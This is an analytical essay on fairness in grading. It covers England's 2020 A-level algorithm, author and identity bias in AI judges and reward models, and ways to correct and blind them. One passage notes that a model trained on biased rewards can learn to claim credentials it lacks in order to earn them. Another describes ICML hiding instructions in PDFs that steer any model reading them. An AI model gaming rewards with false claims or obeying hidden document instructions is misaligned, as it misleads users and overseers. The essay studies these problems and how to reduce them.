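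Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that to treat someone as an individual, one must give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. One must also not disparage her ability to make her own choices. This permits the use of statistics about groups. A teacher may consider a school's results, for example, but must also give reasonable weight to two years of a pupil's essays.

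Much depends on what evidence was reasonably available in the summer of 2020. Ofqual could say that coursework was unfinished or unchecked by the exam boards, and that teachers had received no common training in how to set the grades. For many pupils, the ranking may have been the best comparable evidence of their own efforts. Ruth's case is different because the exam boards also had her GCSE results, which were in the top tenth of the country, and the A* her teachers had submitted. Both pointed to a grade that the school's history ruled out. The exam boards could have given this evidence reasonable weight without accepting every teacher's grade, by identifying pupils whose own records conflicted with the calculated result and having someone look at their work. The Office for Statistics Regulation later recommended something close to this.

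Eidelson's account also explains why the rule for small classes did not solve the problem. The rule gave weight to teachers' judgments when the statistics were poor, but a pupil's own achievements are just as relevant in a large class.

### Forecasts and certificates

Whether Ruth's complaint succeeds also depends on what a grade is for. A university choosing between two applicants is trying to predict how they will do on its course, and evidence about their schools may improve the prediction. That evidence may even favour pupils from schools with poor results, if an A earned there indicates more ability than an A earned with better teaching. An applicant can still object to how the university uses the evidence, but not simply because it made a prediction.

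A certificate records what someone has done or shown they can do. If a pupil solves the problems in a mathematics paper, the results of last year's class don't affect whether she solved them. The school's record may help an examiner guess what she meant by an illegible line, but the examiner should prefer to reread the line or ask her.

A-level grades normally certify how a pupil performed in an exam, and universities then use them in their own forecasts. In 2020, Ofqual forecast how pupils would have performed in exams that never took place, and issued the forecasts as certified grades. Nobody deserves a particular mark in an exam they did not sit, as a defender can point out, but pupils had done two years of work, and their grades would appear on their records beside those of people whose exams someone had marked. A university might have used a forecast that gave Ruth, say, a one-in-three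 chance of an A*, but a plain A concealed that uncertainty.

Keeping the school's record out of the certificate also lets later users decide how much that record should count. A university can make allowances for an applicant's school if the grade reflects only the applicant's performance. If the grade has already been adjusted for the school, the university may count the school twice.

Certification can harm other people. Patients rely on a surgeon's licence as a sign of competence, but the proof shows that, with unshrunken scores, average competence can differ between groups even among people who pass with the same mark. An examining board can reduce that difference without looking at anyone's group by setting a longer exam or adding independent examiners.

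Ofqual did offer pupils the chance to be graded on their own work, in exams that autumn. Ruth could have earned an A* in these whatever her school's past results, but too late for a course that began in September. Most automated graders don't face this delay, because they already have the finished essay or exam answer. If they are unsure of the mark, they or a human examiner can reread the work before considering the school's record.

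## Correcting judges and reward models with knowledge of groups

Ofqual used a school's record to predict its pupils' grades. Developers can similarly use information about groups to correct an AI judge. If the judge overrates answers from one company's models by 5 points on average, developers can subtract 5 points from those answers' scores, although this may be the wrong adjustment for a particular answer. Scoring errors matter especially in reward models, because developers use the rewards to train other models.

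### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, each with a record of which answer a person or an AI judge preferred. Its score for an answer is the reward. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, describe. In it,

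chance that A beats B = σ(reward of A − reward of B),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In training, the penalty for each pair is −log of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. Reducing this penalty raises the reward for features that the chosen answers tend to share, whether or not those features make an answer better.

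Suppose labellers see two equally good answers and choose the one with a certain source cue 60% of the time. The reward model fits their choices best if the cue adds log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, to the reward. If the answer with the cue would otherwise score 0.3 lower than the other answer, it still scores 0.1 higher, and the model predicts that labellers will choose it σ(0.1), or about 52.5%, of the time.

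These percentages describe the labellers' choices. A developer who uses the reward model to select answers normally takes the one with the higher reward. In both cases, that would always be the answer with the cue, even if labellers preferred it only modestly.

### How a cue gets in and what it teaches

Most AI judges favour text labelled as human-written. If a developer uses such a judge to pick the preferred answers in training pairs and leaves the author labels in, the reward model can learn to reward the label itself. Removing the labels after judging may not be enough. If they were accurate, the preferred answers will also tend to share the favoured source's style, and the reward model can learn to reward that style. Human raters who know or guess the author can have the same effect.

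A model trained on the reward can learn to use only the cues it can produce. It can't change a name in a separate field, but it can claim to be a doctor or avoid a dialect. In image generation, *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the people in a picture helped predict its score from reward models meant to measure image quality. Optimising images for those scores shifted the people in them toward particular demographic groups, even when the prompt did not specify any.

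Cues about the user can also affect rewards. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical answers under prompts that differed only in a demographic detail, and rewards were systematically higher under the white and male versions. If training compares only answers to the same prompt, a bonus that every answer receives cancels out. But each answer also received a bonus of about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender under the prompt it was originally written for. This second bonus would not cancel out and could teach a model to tailor its answers to the user's race or gender.

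### Direct tests with identity cues

Most research on bias in reward models concerns length, formatting or confident wording. The few direct tests of cues about the author mainly cover stated gender and race, not a famous name or institution. Some research also covers dialect. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Mire and colleagues which found that reward models penalise African American Language.

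Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on public preference data, then added a short sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of an answer. One model, built on Llama 2 7B and trained on answers from a Reddit legal advice forum, agreed with the forum's votes on 79% of pairs. Given two copies of the same answer, it chose the one with "I am a woman" over the one with no added sentence 98.8% of the time, and over the one with "I am a man" 90% of the time. It chose "I am black" over "I am white" 79% of the time.

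Even a tiny bonus decides a comparison between identical answers, so the effect on accuracy better shows the size of the preference. Adding "I am a woman" to only the worse answer reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points, while adding it to both answers made almost no difference. The bonus outweighed the difference in quality in roughly one pair in five.

The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on data from four Reddit forums generally preferred any of the added sentences to none, and women to men. Those trained on Anthropic's data, where machines had written the answers, preferred no added sentence, and often preferred "white" to "black". Personal statements are more natural on a forum than in a chatbot's answer, which probably explains part of the difference. The underlying language models had varied preferences before this training but became much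 more alike after training on the same data, which suggests that the data were the main cause.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested more recent reward models with the JudgeBiasBench benchmark. They took pairs where the model had chosen the better answer and added a statement of gender or race to that answer. Seven reward models switched to the worse answer in 15% to 35% of cases for gender and 18% to 55% for race. Seven general-purpose language models, acting as judges, switched in 9% to 22% of cases for gender and 13% to 30% for race. Because only one answer in each pair had a statement, the test can't separate a bias against a group from a penalty for irrelevant sentences. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing "I am a woman" with "I am a man".

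Both teams also tried to remove the bias through training. Kumar and colleagues added three versions of each training pair, with randomly chosen identity statements on the two answers, so that in these versions the statements did not help predict which answer would win. This greatly reduced the effect of the statements on accuracy, with little loss on ordinary pairs. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, though less than training with statements about gender did.

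Zhou and colleagues instead trained the models on extra wrong answers that had the misleading feature. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B then switched from a right choice to a wrong one in 9.3% of cases, compared with 31.2% after ordinary training. However, it was more accurate on pairs with misleading features (83.7%) than on the original pairs (77.2%). In most of these tests, as in the training, the feature was on the worse answer, so the model may have learned to treat it as a sign of a mistake. If the feature were an author's name, such training could make the model penalise the author instead of favouring them. Putting the feature on good and bad answers equally often is safer.

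### Multicalibrating a judge

Developers can also correct a judge's output without changing the judge. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) does this for judges that compare two answers. The base score is the judge's stated confidence, between 0 and 1, that a person would prefer the first answer. If the scores are calibrated, people prefer the first answer in, say, 70% of the cases scored 0.7. Multicalibration requires this to hold within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall.

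CaLLM defines three sets of groups, based on which answer the judge sees first, which is longer, and whether neither, one or both come from the judge's own model family. Own-family bias would appear as too much confidence in answers from that family. The standard method for correcting such errors has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons for which both the judge's confidence and a person's choice are available.
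2. For each group and each band of confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6, calculate the average difference between people's choices and the judge's confidence.
3. Find a group and band where this difference exceeds a set tolerance, and shift every confidence in it by that difference.
4. Recalculate the differences and repeat until none exceeds the tolerance.

The corrections must be repeated because correcting for long answers, for example, may upset an earlier correction for answers from the judge's own model family. Shifting a share p of the scores by their average error d reduces the average squared error over all comparisons by p × d². Correcting an average error of 0.1 in a fifth of comparisons therefore reduces it by 0.002. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end after a limited number of such corrections.

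CaLLM uses a program called MCGrad, which uses decision trees to search for groups and does not need a list of them. For each comparison, MCGrad receives the judge's confidence and a compressed numerical summary of how the two answers differ. A second version of CaLLM also receives the group labels. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, a bias can survive in the first version if the summary misses both part of the judge's error and part of the information about group membership. Supplying the group label removes this source of bias.

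The main experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model from Meta, as the judge on five datasets. The table compares CaLLM with two simpler corrections. Temperature scaling makes all confidences more or less extreme by a common factor, and Platt scaling can also shift them all in one direction. These two corrections had the same results to two decimal places. Log loss measures error and penalises confident mistakes heavily, so lower is better.

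| Dataset | Comparisons | Accuracy, judge alone | Accuracy, temperature or Platt scaling | Accuracy, CaLLM | Log loss, temperature or Platt scaling | Log loss, CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (helpfulness of answers to safety prompts) | 73,900 | 63% | 64% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 53,800 | 63% | 65% | 68% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| PPE (users' votes in several languages) | 10,200 | 64% | 65% | 67% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
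| RewardBench (checked answers) | 3,000 | 86% | 88% | 93% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench (experts' votes) | 709 | 79% | 80% | 81% | 0.43 | 0.41 |

CaLLM was more accurate on every dataset, by 1 to 5 percentage points. It also had lower calibration errors than both simpler methods for every set of groups that could be tested. But its accuracy may have risen partly because it learned from thousands of human choices what people like in an answer, which temperature and Platt scaling can't do. Comparing it with a model trained on the same inputs for accuracy alone would help show how much of the gain came from correcting bias.

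In the groups for the judge's own family, the largest calibration error fell from 16.1% to 2.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 15.0% to 4.8% on PPE. But the judge's original errors for family matched those for position to two decimal places on both datasets, so most of the error was probably a general fault in the judge's confidence, not favouritism toward Meta's models. On MT-Bench, the smallest dataset, the family error fell only from 12.0% to 11.9%.

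### Whether the correction depends on the source

The CaLLM corrector can adjust an answer's score based on its source, even when it isn't told the source. One version receives the source directly through group labels. The other doesn't, but decision trees could identify from its inputs, with about 98% accuracy, which answers came from the judge's own model family.

In an invented example, a judge built by Meta compares four answers from Meta's models with four from rivals. It is 55% confident in the Meta answer each time, but people prefer the Meta answers only 45% of the time on average. The corrector subtracts 10 percentage points from each of the judge's confidence scores.

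| Meta answer | People who prefer it | Judge's confidence | Corrected confidence | Error before, in points | Error after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 55% | 45% | −10 | −20 |
| B | 45% | 55% | 45% | +10 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 55% | 45% | +15 | +5 |
| D | 30% | 55% | 45% | +25 | +15 |
| Average | 45% | 55% | 45% | +10 | 0 |

The correction removes the group's average error and raises the judge's overall agreement with people's choices from 45% to 55%. But it changes answer A from a win to a loss, even though most people preferred A and the judge had already underrated it. If another company's model had written the same answer, it would have kept its 55% and won.

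Subtracting 10 points would be fair if the judge had added 10 points to every Meta answer. Popov's experiments suggest that judges often don't add the same amount each time, since the effect of a file name varied from text to text. A corrector could treat answer A separately if its inputs showed how A differed from the others and it had enough similar comparisons to learn from. Small groups rarely provide enough of them.

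Multicalibration can create a label effect in a judge that had none. In the earlier example with a reading error of 10, a blind judge would give two papers that read as an 80 the same score, even if their authors came from groups averaging 70 and 60. A multicalibrator given the groups would change the scores to 75 and 70, exactly as shrinkage does. This invites the same complaint as England's 2020 grades, that equal work received unequal marks.

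*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* acknowledges that its definition of bias does not show whether an attribute influenced the judge. A group's average error may come from the label, from the group's writing style or from the judge's difficulty with the subjects the group writes about. To isolate the label's effect, a developer has to change the label and keep the answer the same.

The method also treats people's choices as correct. The answers in these comparisons were anonymous, but if people had seen the authors' names, calibrating the judge to their choices would have passed on to it any bias they had.

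### Editing the reward model itself

Two recent methods change how a reward model calculates its scores, without retraining it. The first, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, changes only the last step. The earlier layers of a reward model turn the question and answer into a list of numbers, h. The last step, called the reward head, multiplies these numbers by a list of weights, w, and adds up the results. BiasReducer replaces the weights with

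w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C,

where C is the direction in which h tends to move as an attribute such as length increases, and λ sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose h has two numbers, only the first of which tracks length, and the weights are (2, 1). Two answers that differ only by 0.2 in the first number get rewards 0.4 apart. With λ = 0.5, the weights become (1, 1) and the gap falls to 0.2. With λ = 1, they become (0, 1) and the gap disappears. With λ = 1.5, they become (−1, 1), and the longer answer gets a reward 0.2 lower.

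BiasReducer covers length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy (agreeing with or deferring to the user). It finds the directions with a small additional network, trained on about 54,000 preference pairs and on answers rewritten to have more or less of most of these attributes. For each attribute, it chooses the λ that changes rewards most without reducing accuracy on separate pairs by more than 2 points. Given a new set of answers, it ranks the attributes by their influence on the rewards and combines up to four edits. This requires no labels showing which answers people preferred.

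Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on seven parts of JudgeBiasBench. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8% (about chance), was on 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred the shorter answer although the longer one had at least as much formatting. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on these pairs, so a higher score doesn't show whether a preference for length was removed or reversed.

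The effect on models trained with the edited rewards is more reassuring. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote 274 words per answer before training. Training with an original reward model raised this to 331, while the edited version raised it only to 285. On a ten-point scale, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers' quality 4.24 before training, 4.29 with the original rewards and 4.53 with the edited ones.

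The other method, by Shinoda and colleagues, adjusts neurons inside the network. It first finds those whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores an answer, the method replaces the activity of these neurons, which make up less than 2% of the total, with their median values from a set of 500 examples. This is meant to estimate what the rewards would be if the two answers did not differ in these features.

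The neuron method had small effects on accuracy. On the hard part of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other. Deducting reward for length raised accuracy on the hard part to 51.3% and 59.6%, but reduced it by 3 and 6 points on easy pairs, where the better answer has the more elaborate style. The neuron method changed accuracy on easy pairs by half a point, down for one model and up for the other.

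Shinoda and colleagues also used the adjusted reward models to choose training data for two language models. This raised the language models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo in all four combinations, by 0.4 to 4.4 points after controlling for answer length. Their answers stayed about as long as before, so shorter answers did not cause the gain.

Neither study tested source cues. Liu and colleagues used the part of JudgeBiasBench about authority, in which a wrong answer cites an impressive reference, but left out the parts about gender and race. Shinoda and colleagues studied five features, all of them stylistic.

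Both methods could in principle suit source cues better than multicalibration, because they apply the same change to the reward model for every answer and don't use a group's average record to decide how far to move an individual score. They would work best on a cue separate from the content, such as a name or a stated identity. But a dialect runs through the whole answer, so suppressing the parts of the network that respond to it might also remove some of the meaning. Kumar and colleagues' test would be a good check. It puts each identity statement on the better answer and then on the worse one, so it could detect both a remaining preference and an overcorrection.

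## Hiding the author from the judge

Blinding removes a cue, such as the author's name, from the input, so the developer doesn't have to work out how far it moved the score. Editing a reward model instead weakens its response to a cue it has already read. Blinding suits an AI judge better than a human referee, who may have heard the author present the paper and whose memory nobody can inspect. The operator of an AI judge can save its input and search it for names. However, the operator can't inspect everything the model learned in training, and some of that knowledge may help it recognise an author.

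Hiding the author's identity matters more as journals find reasons to rely on AI reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat unusually good human reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They list favouritism toward authors who are famous, senior or at prestigious institutions among the known worries about AI reviews.

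### The steps for one manuscript

Suppose a journal receives a paper in a file called "Okafor_Lagos_resubmission.pdf", with a title page, acknowledgments and a link to the author's code. An editor could blind it as follows.

1. Record the authors' names, check for conflicts of interest and give the paper a random number. Keep the list that links numbers to names away from the judge.
2. Convert the PDF to plain text and separate images, and name the new files after the random number. This discards the old file name and the document's hidden properties, which often include the author's name.
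3. Delete names, affiliations, acknowledgments, grant numbers and links to personal pages. Change "our earlier study" to "an earlier study", and replace the link to the code with an anonymous copy.
4. Leave out earlier scores, reviews and revision numbers. Open a new session with no web search and no memory of other conversations.
5. Save the exact input that the model receives, and search it for each author's name, university and email address.
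6. In a separate session, ask the same model who wrote the paper. If it answers correctly, reword the title and abstract and ask again.
7. Score the paper in a new session, and store the score before revealing anything about the author.

The editor needs to search the exact input the judge receives because other software can change it before it gets there. When Popov tried to upload files through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, OpenRouter cut off the file names, so he had to write them into the prompt. Other software could add a name.

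A PDF can also contain text that people don't see. The organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, used such text to catch reviewers who broke a ban on language models. They hid instructions in the papers' PDFs telling any model that read them to include two particular phrases in its output. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method flagged around 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. An AI judge could read an author's name hidden in a file in the same way.

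Cleaning the file may not be enough to hide that an AI model wrote the text. Popov notes that European law now requires AI developers to put machine-readable marks in their models' output, and that these marks and the models' habitual phrases are harder to remove than a file name.

### Recognising an author from the research

In the prestige experiment, Howell and colleagues removed names and journal identifiers from the ten PNAS papers, but GPT-4o-mini could still identify who wrote six of them until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts. The model had no internet access, and the published versions had appeared after its training data ended. The researchers attribute the leak to preprints, working papers and press coverage that had circulated earlier.

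A model may also recognise an author from the kind of research, without having seen the paper in training. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested this on more than 12,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, using two models trained on data up to 2023. They removed papers that matched an earlier preprint. Each model saw only a paper's title, its abstract, and the names of its last author and four people who had not worked on it. The model then ranked the five names from most to least likely author.

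| Who ranked the names | The other four candidates | True author ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Any | 20% |
| Graduate researchers | Specialists in related topics | 11% |
| Llama 3-70B | Specialists found through OpenAlex | 37% |
| Llama 3-70B | Specialists found through Semantic Scholar | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Specialists found through Semantic Scholar | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Researchers from any field | 69% |

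Chance is a better benchmark for Qwen's 42% than the human result, which Gloire and Mitra say it improves on nearly fourfold. The researchers who served as human judges did worse than chance, and they ranked the true author last in 39% of cases, compared with 20% for random ranking. Twenty of them judged five machine-learning papers each, so bad luck probably doesn't explain this. They may have preferred names they recognized, or tied confidence scores may have counted against the true author. Against specialists, the models did about twice as well as chance.

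To see which authors were most exposed, Gloire and Mitra took each model's top names until they accounted for half of its stated confidence. This usually gave about two names, and two chosen at random would include the true author 40% of the time. The models' lists included the true author for about 66% of medical papers and 58% of computer science papers. Medicine may have more widely separated subfields, which would make its researchers easier to tell apart.

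Seniority made little difference. The lists included a paper's most published author 54% of the time and its least published author 52% of the time. By contrast, Howell and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers often recognise senior and well-established authors in particular. A model with five names to choose from may identify a junior researcher because it has enough information about the other four to rule them out.

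An ordinary judge has no such list. When Gloire and Mitra asked models to name likely authors freely, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Without a list, the main risk is probably to authors whose paper has already circulated, as with the PNAS articles. But all three models in these two studies are at least two years old, and newer ones may recognise more people. A judge with web search could also look up the title.

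### Whether recognition changes the score

A judge that can name an author when asked may not take the author into account when scoring. Neither study tested whether it does. Howell and colleagues reworded the papers to prevent recognition, and Gloire and Mitra did not ask their models to judge quality.

A direct test would have the model score each paper twice, once as written and once reworded until the model could no longer name the author. Rewording might change the score for other reasons, so the test would also need papers whose authors the model could not name in either version. If rewording lowered scores more for papers by famous authors the model had recognised than for papers by authors it had not, recognition had probably raised the original scores.

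In human review, hiding authors' names can change decisions. In 1991, Rebecca Blank published a randomised trial at the *American Economic Review* that compared single-blind review with double-blind review, which also hides the author from the reviewer. Howell and colleagues, summarising the research, report that double-blind review significantly reduced acceptance rates for authors from highly ranked institutions. The lower rates could reflect less favouritism, the loss of useful evidence or both, so they don't show which decisions were better. Popov points out that the trial took place before economists posted working papers online, so referees had fewer ways to find out who wrote a paper.

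Hiding authors' names can help obscure authors even if reviewers still recognise famous ones. Suppose the journal in the experiment on Vernon Smith's finance paper had hidden both authors' names, but reviewers had recognised Smith's work and not his former student's. The student's rejection rate would then have been about 48% instead of 65%, while Smith's would have stayed at about 23%.

### What the tools in use receive

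The fullest public account of a working system comes from AAAI, a large AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 meeting. Each paper also had at least two human reviews, and authors and human reviewers were anonymous to one another. The model received the submitted PDF and a text version of it. It gave no scores or recommendations, so any effect of an author's identity would have appeared in its comments.

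The description of how AAAI prepared the files covers image resolution and text conversion, but not file names or hidden document properties. To make manipulation harder, the organisers also withheld the exact prompts. One stage of the system could search the web for related work and was instructed to use only published papers, not preprints. The search could still have turned up the submission's own preprint, with its authors' names. Later stages received the results of earlier ones, so those names could have reached the final review.

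AAAI checked for leaks by having a second model read the finished reviews for revealed identities and for judgments that might reflect gender or geography. People inspected the reviews it flagged and found several papers that broke anonymity, for example through acknowledgments or links to public websites. The second model never saw the papers, so the first had probably mentioned these leaks in its reviews. This suggests that an AI reviewer can notice who wrote a paper, though the hidden prompts may have asked it to look. The check would have missed a name that influenced a review without appearing in it. This is a serious gap because AI judges rarely mention the labels that change their verdicts.

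Less is public about Refine, the AI refereeing service that economics journals have adopted. Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026) quotes its announcement, which names the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society as partners. In *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, Rousseau (2026) told the Association's members that its journals would use the tool on papers that editors had invited authors to revise or were seriously considering inviting them to revise. The journals will use it only to find technical mistakes, not to judge a paper's importance or screen submissions in bulk. Authors see the feedback and may ignore suggestions they don't find useful.

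These limits reduce how much an author's name can affect the decision on a paper, although a tool could still check an unknown author's work more closely for mistakes. Rousseau's announcement covers data retention but not whether the journals remove names before sending a paper to Refine. Most economics journals show reviewers the authors' names, so the journals may well send Refine the title page too.

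ICML 2026 tested two rules for human reviewers, who chose their own tools, and did not run an official AI reviewer. One rule banned language models. The other let reviewers give a submission to a model that met privacy conditions, to help them understand the paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. ICML hides authors' names from reviewers, but the rules did not specify whether a tool could search the web for those names.

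Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive rule to the ban and compared them with 15,191 that stayed. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Gains for famous authors and losses for obscure ones could still cancel out in these averages. The organisers could check for this because they know who wrote each paper.

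A rule about what a model may see also works only if reviewers follow it. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted to at least one forbidden use. Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence* that Elsevier, a large journal publisher, lets reviewers use AI to improve the wording of their own reports but tells them not to share submitted manuscripts with it. If reviewers comply, the tool never judges the paper, but a reviewer who knows the author's name may already have let that name affect the report.

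### What blinding costs

A blind judge can't tell whether it has a conflict of interest with a paper's author. Editors normally avoid sending a paper to the author's colleague or rival. An AI judge can have a similar conflict because its developer has commercial interests. OpenAI donated the computing credits for AAAI's reviews, and its model very likely reviewed papers by researchers at rival companies. Someone who knows who wrote the paper therefore has to check for conflicts and choose a suitable model before the blind review begins.

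Blinding also removes evidence about claims that a reader can't check from the page, such as whether a laboratory ran an experiment as described. Under the shrinkage formula, a judge loses less from this if it can assess the work accurately from the text. The loss is therefore smallest for work that the judge can check directly, such as a mathematical proof or a program it can run.

Thorough blinding can also damage the paper. If an editor deletes a link to the data without supplying an anonymous copy, the judge loses a way to check the results. Rewording a title and abstract may make the contribution clearer or more obscure. Howell and colleagues gave every invented author the same reworded text, so the rewording did not distort their comparison between universities. A journal, however, would be comparing papers that it had reworded to different degrees.

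Removing the author's name may also lower scores slightly, as it seemed to in experiments by Popov and by Howell and colleagues. A journal that blinded only some submissions could put those at a disadvantage. It should blind all of them and set its pass mark using blind scores.

### Revealing the source after the score

Staged disclosure can recover some of the evidence lost by hiding the author. The judge scores the anonymous paper, and the journal stores that score before anyone considers the source. The record then shows how much the source changed the result.

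In the simplest version, only the editor learns the source and applies the shrinkage formula. If the formula lowers a blind score from 80 to 78, the editor can explain the two-point deduction and knows the judge has not already made it. The author can still object to losing marks because of other people's work. An editor who agrees could keep the blind score and use the source only to decide what to verify, for instance by asking for raw data.

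Another version tells the judge the source after it has given a first score and asks it to reconsider. Neither Howell and colleagues nor Popov tested this, because they scored every version in a separate session. Earlier experiments suggest that the judge might stay too close to its first score, as GPT-4.1 did with other earlier scores, and ignore useful evidence. Or it might abandon a sound reading, as Claude Opus 4.7 often did when told in a note that an expert disagreed.

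Starting from the same blind score, a test could give the judge the true source, a false source or an irrelevant note of equal length, then ask it to score the paper again. The irrelevant note would show how much scores change merely because the judge reconsiders. The false source would show whether the judge responds to the name itself, regardless of who wrote the paper.

### Averaging several judges

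When a cue can't be removed, Popov suggests averaging the scores of several models over repeated runs. He did not test this, but his results allow a rough check. The table shows how much higher or lower each model scored his four texts under Chen's name than under Sergey's. The last column is the average of the three models.

| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Average of the three |
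|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 | −0.12 |
| Chess survey | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 | +0.16 |

Averaging scores across models protects against the worst single result. The book extract loses 0.12 points instead of the 0.35 it would lose with Gemini alone. But the typical gap between the two names' scores, ignoring direction, falls only from 0.14 to 0.12. Each figure already averages 152 runs per name, so running the same models more often would not help much.

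The panel does better with labels that credit an AI model. Claude raised its scores for three of the four texts under these labels, while the other two models lowered theirs, so the errors partly cancel and the typical effect falls from 0.17 to 0.07. But on the 90 AI-written texts, all three models gave higher scores under human names, by similar amounts, so their average would still be 0.12 points higher under human names.

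Models from different companies may share many such associations. When Gloire and Mitra combined Qwen's and Llama's guesses about authors, the true author came first 42% of the time, no more often than with Qwen alone, because the two models tended to make the same mistakes. A journal choosing a panel of models should therefore first measure how much author labels change each model's scores on the same texts. Three models that favour the same names will cost three times as much as one and give nearly the same unfair result.
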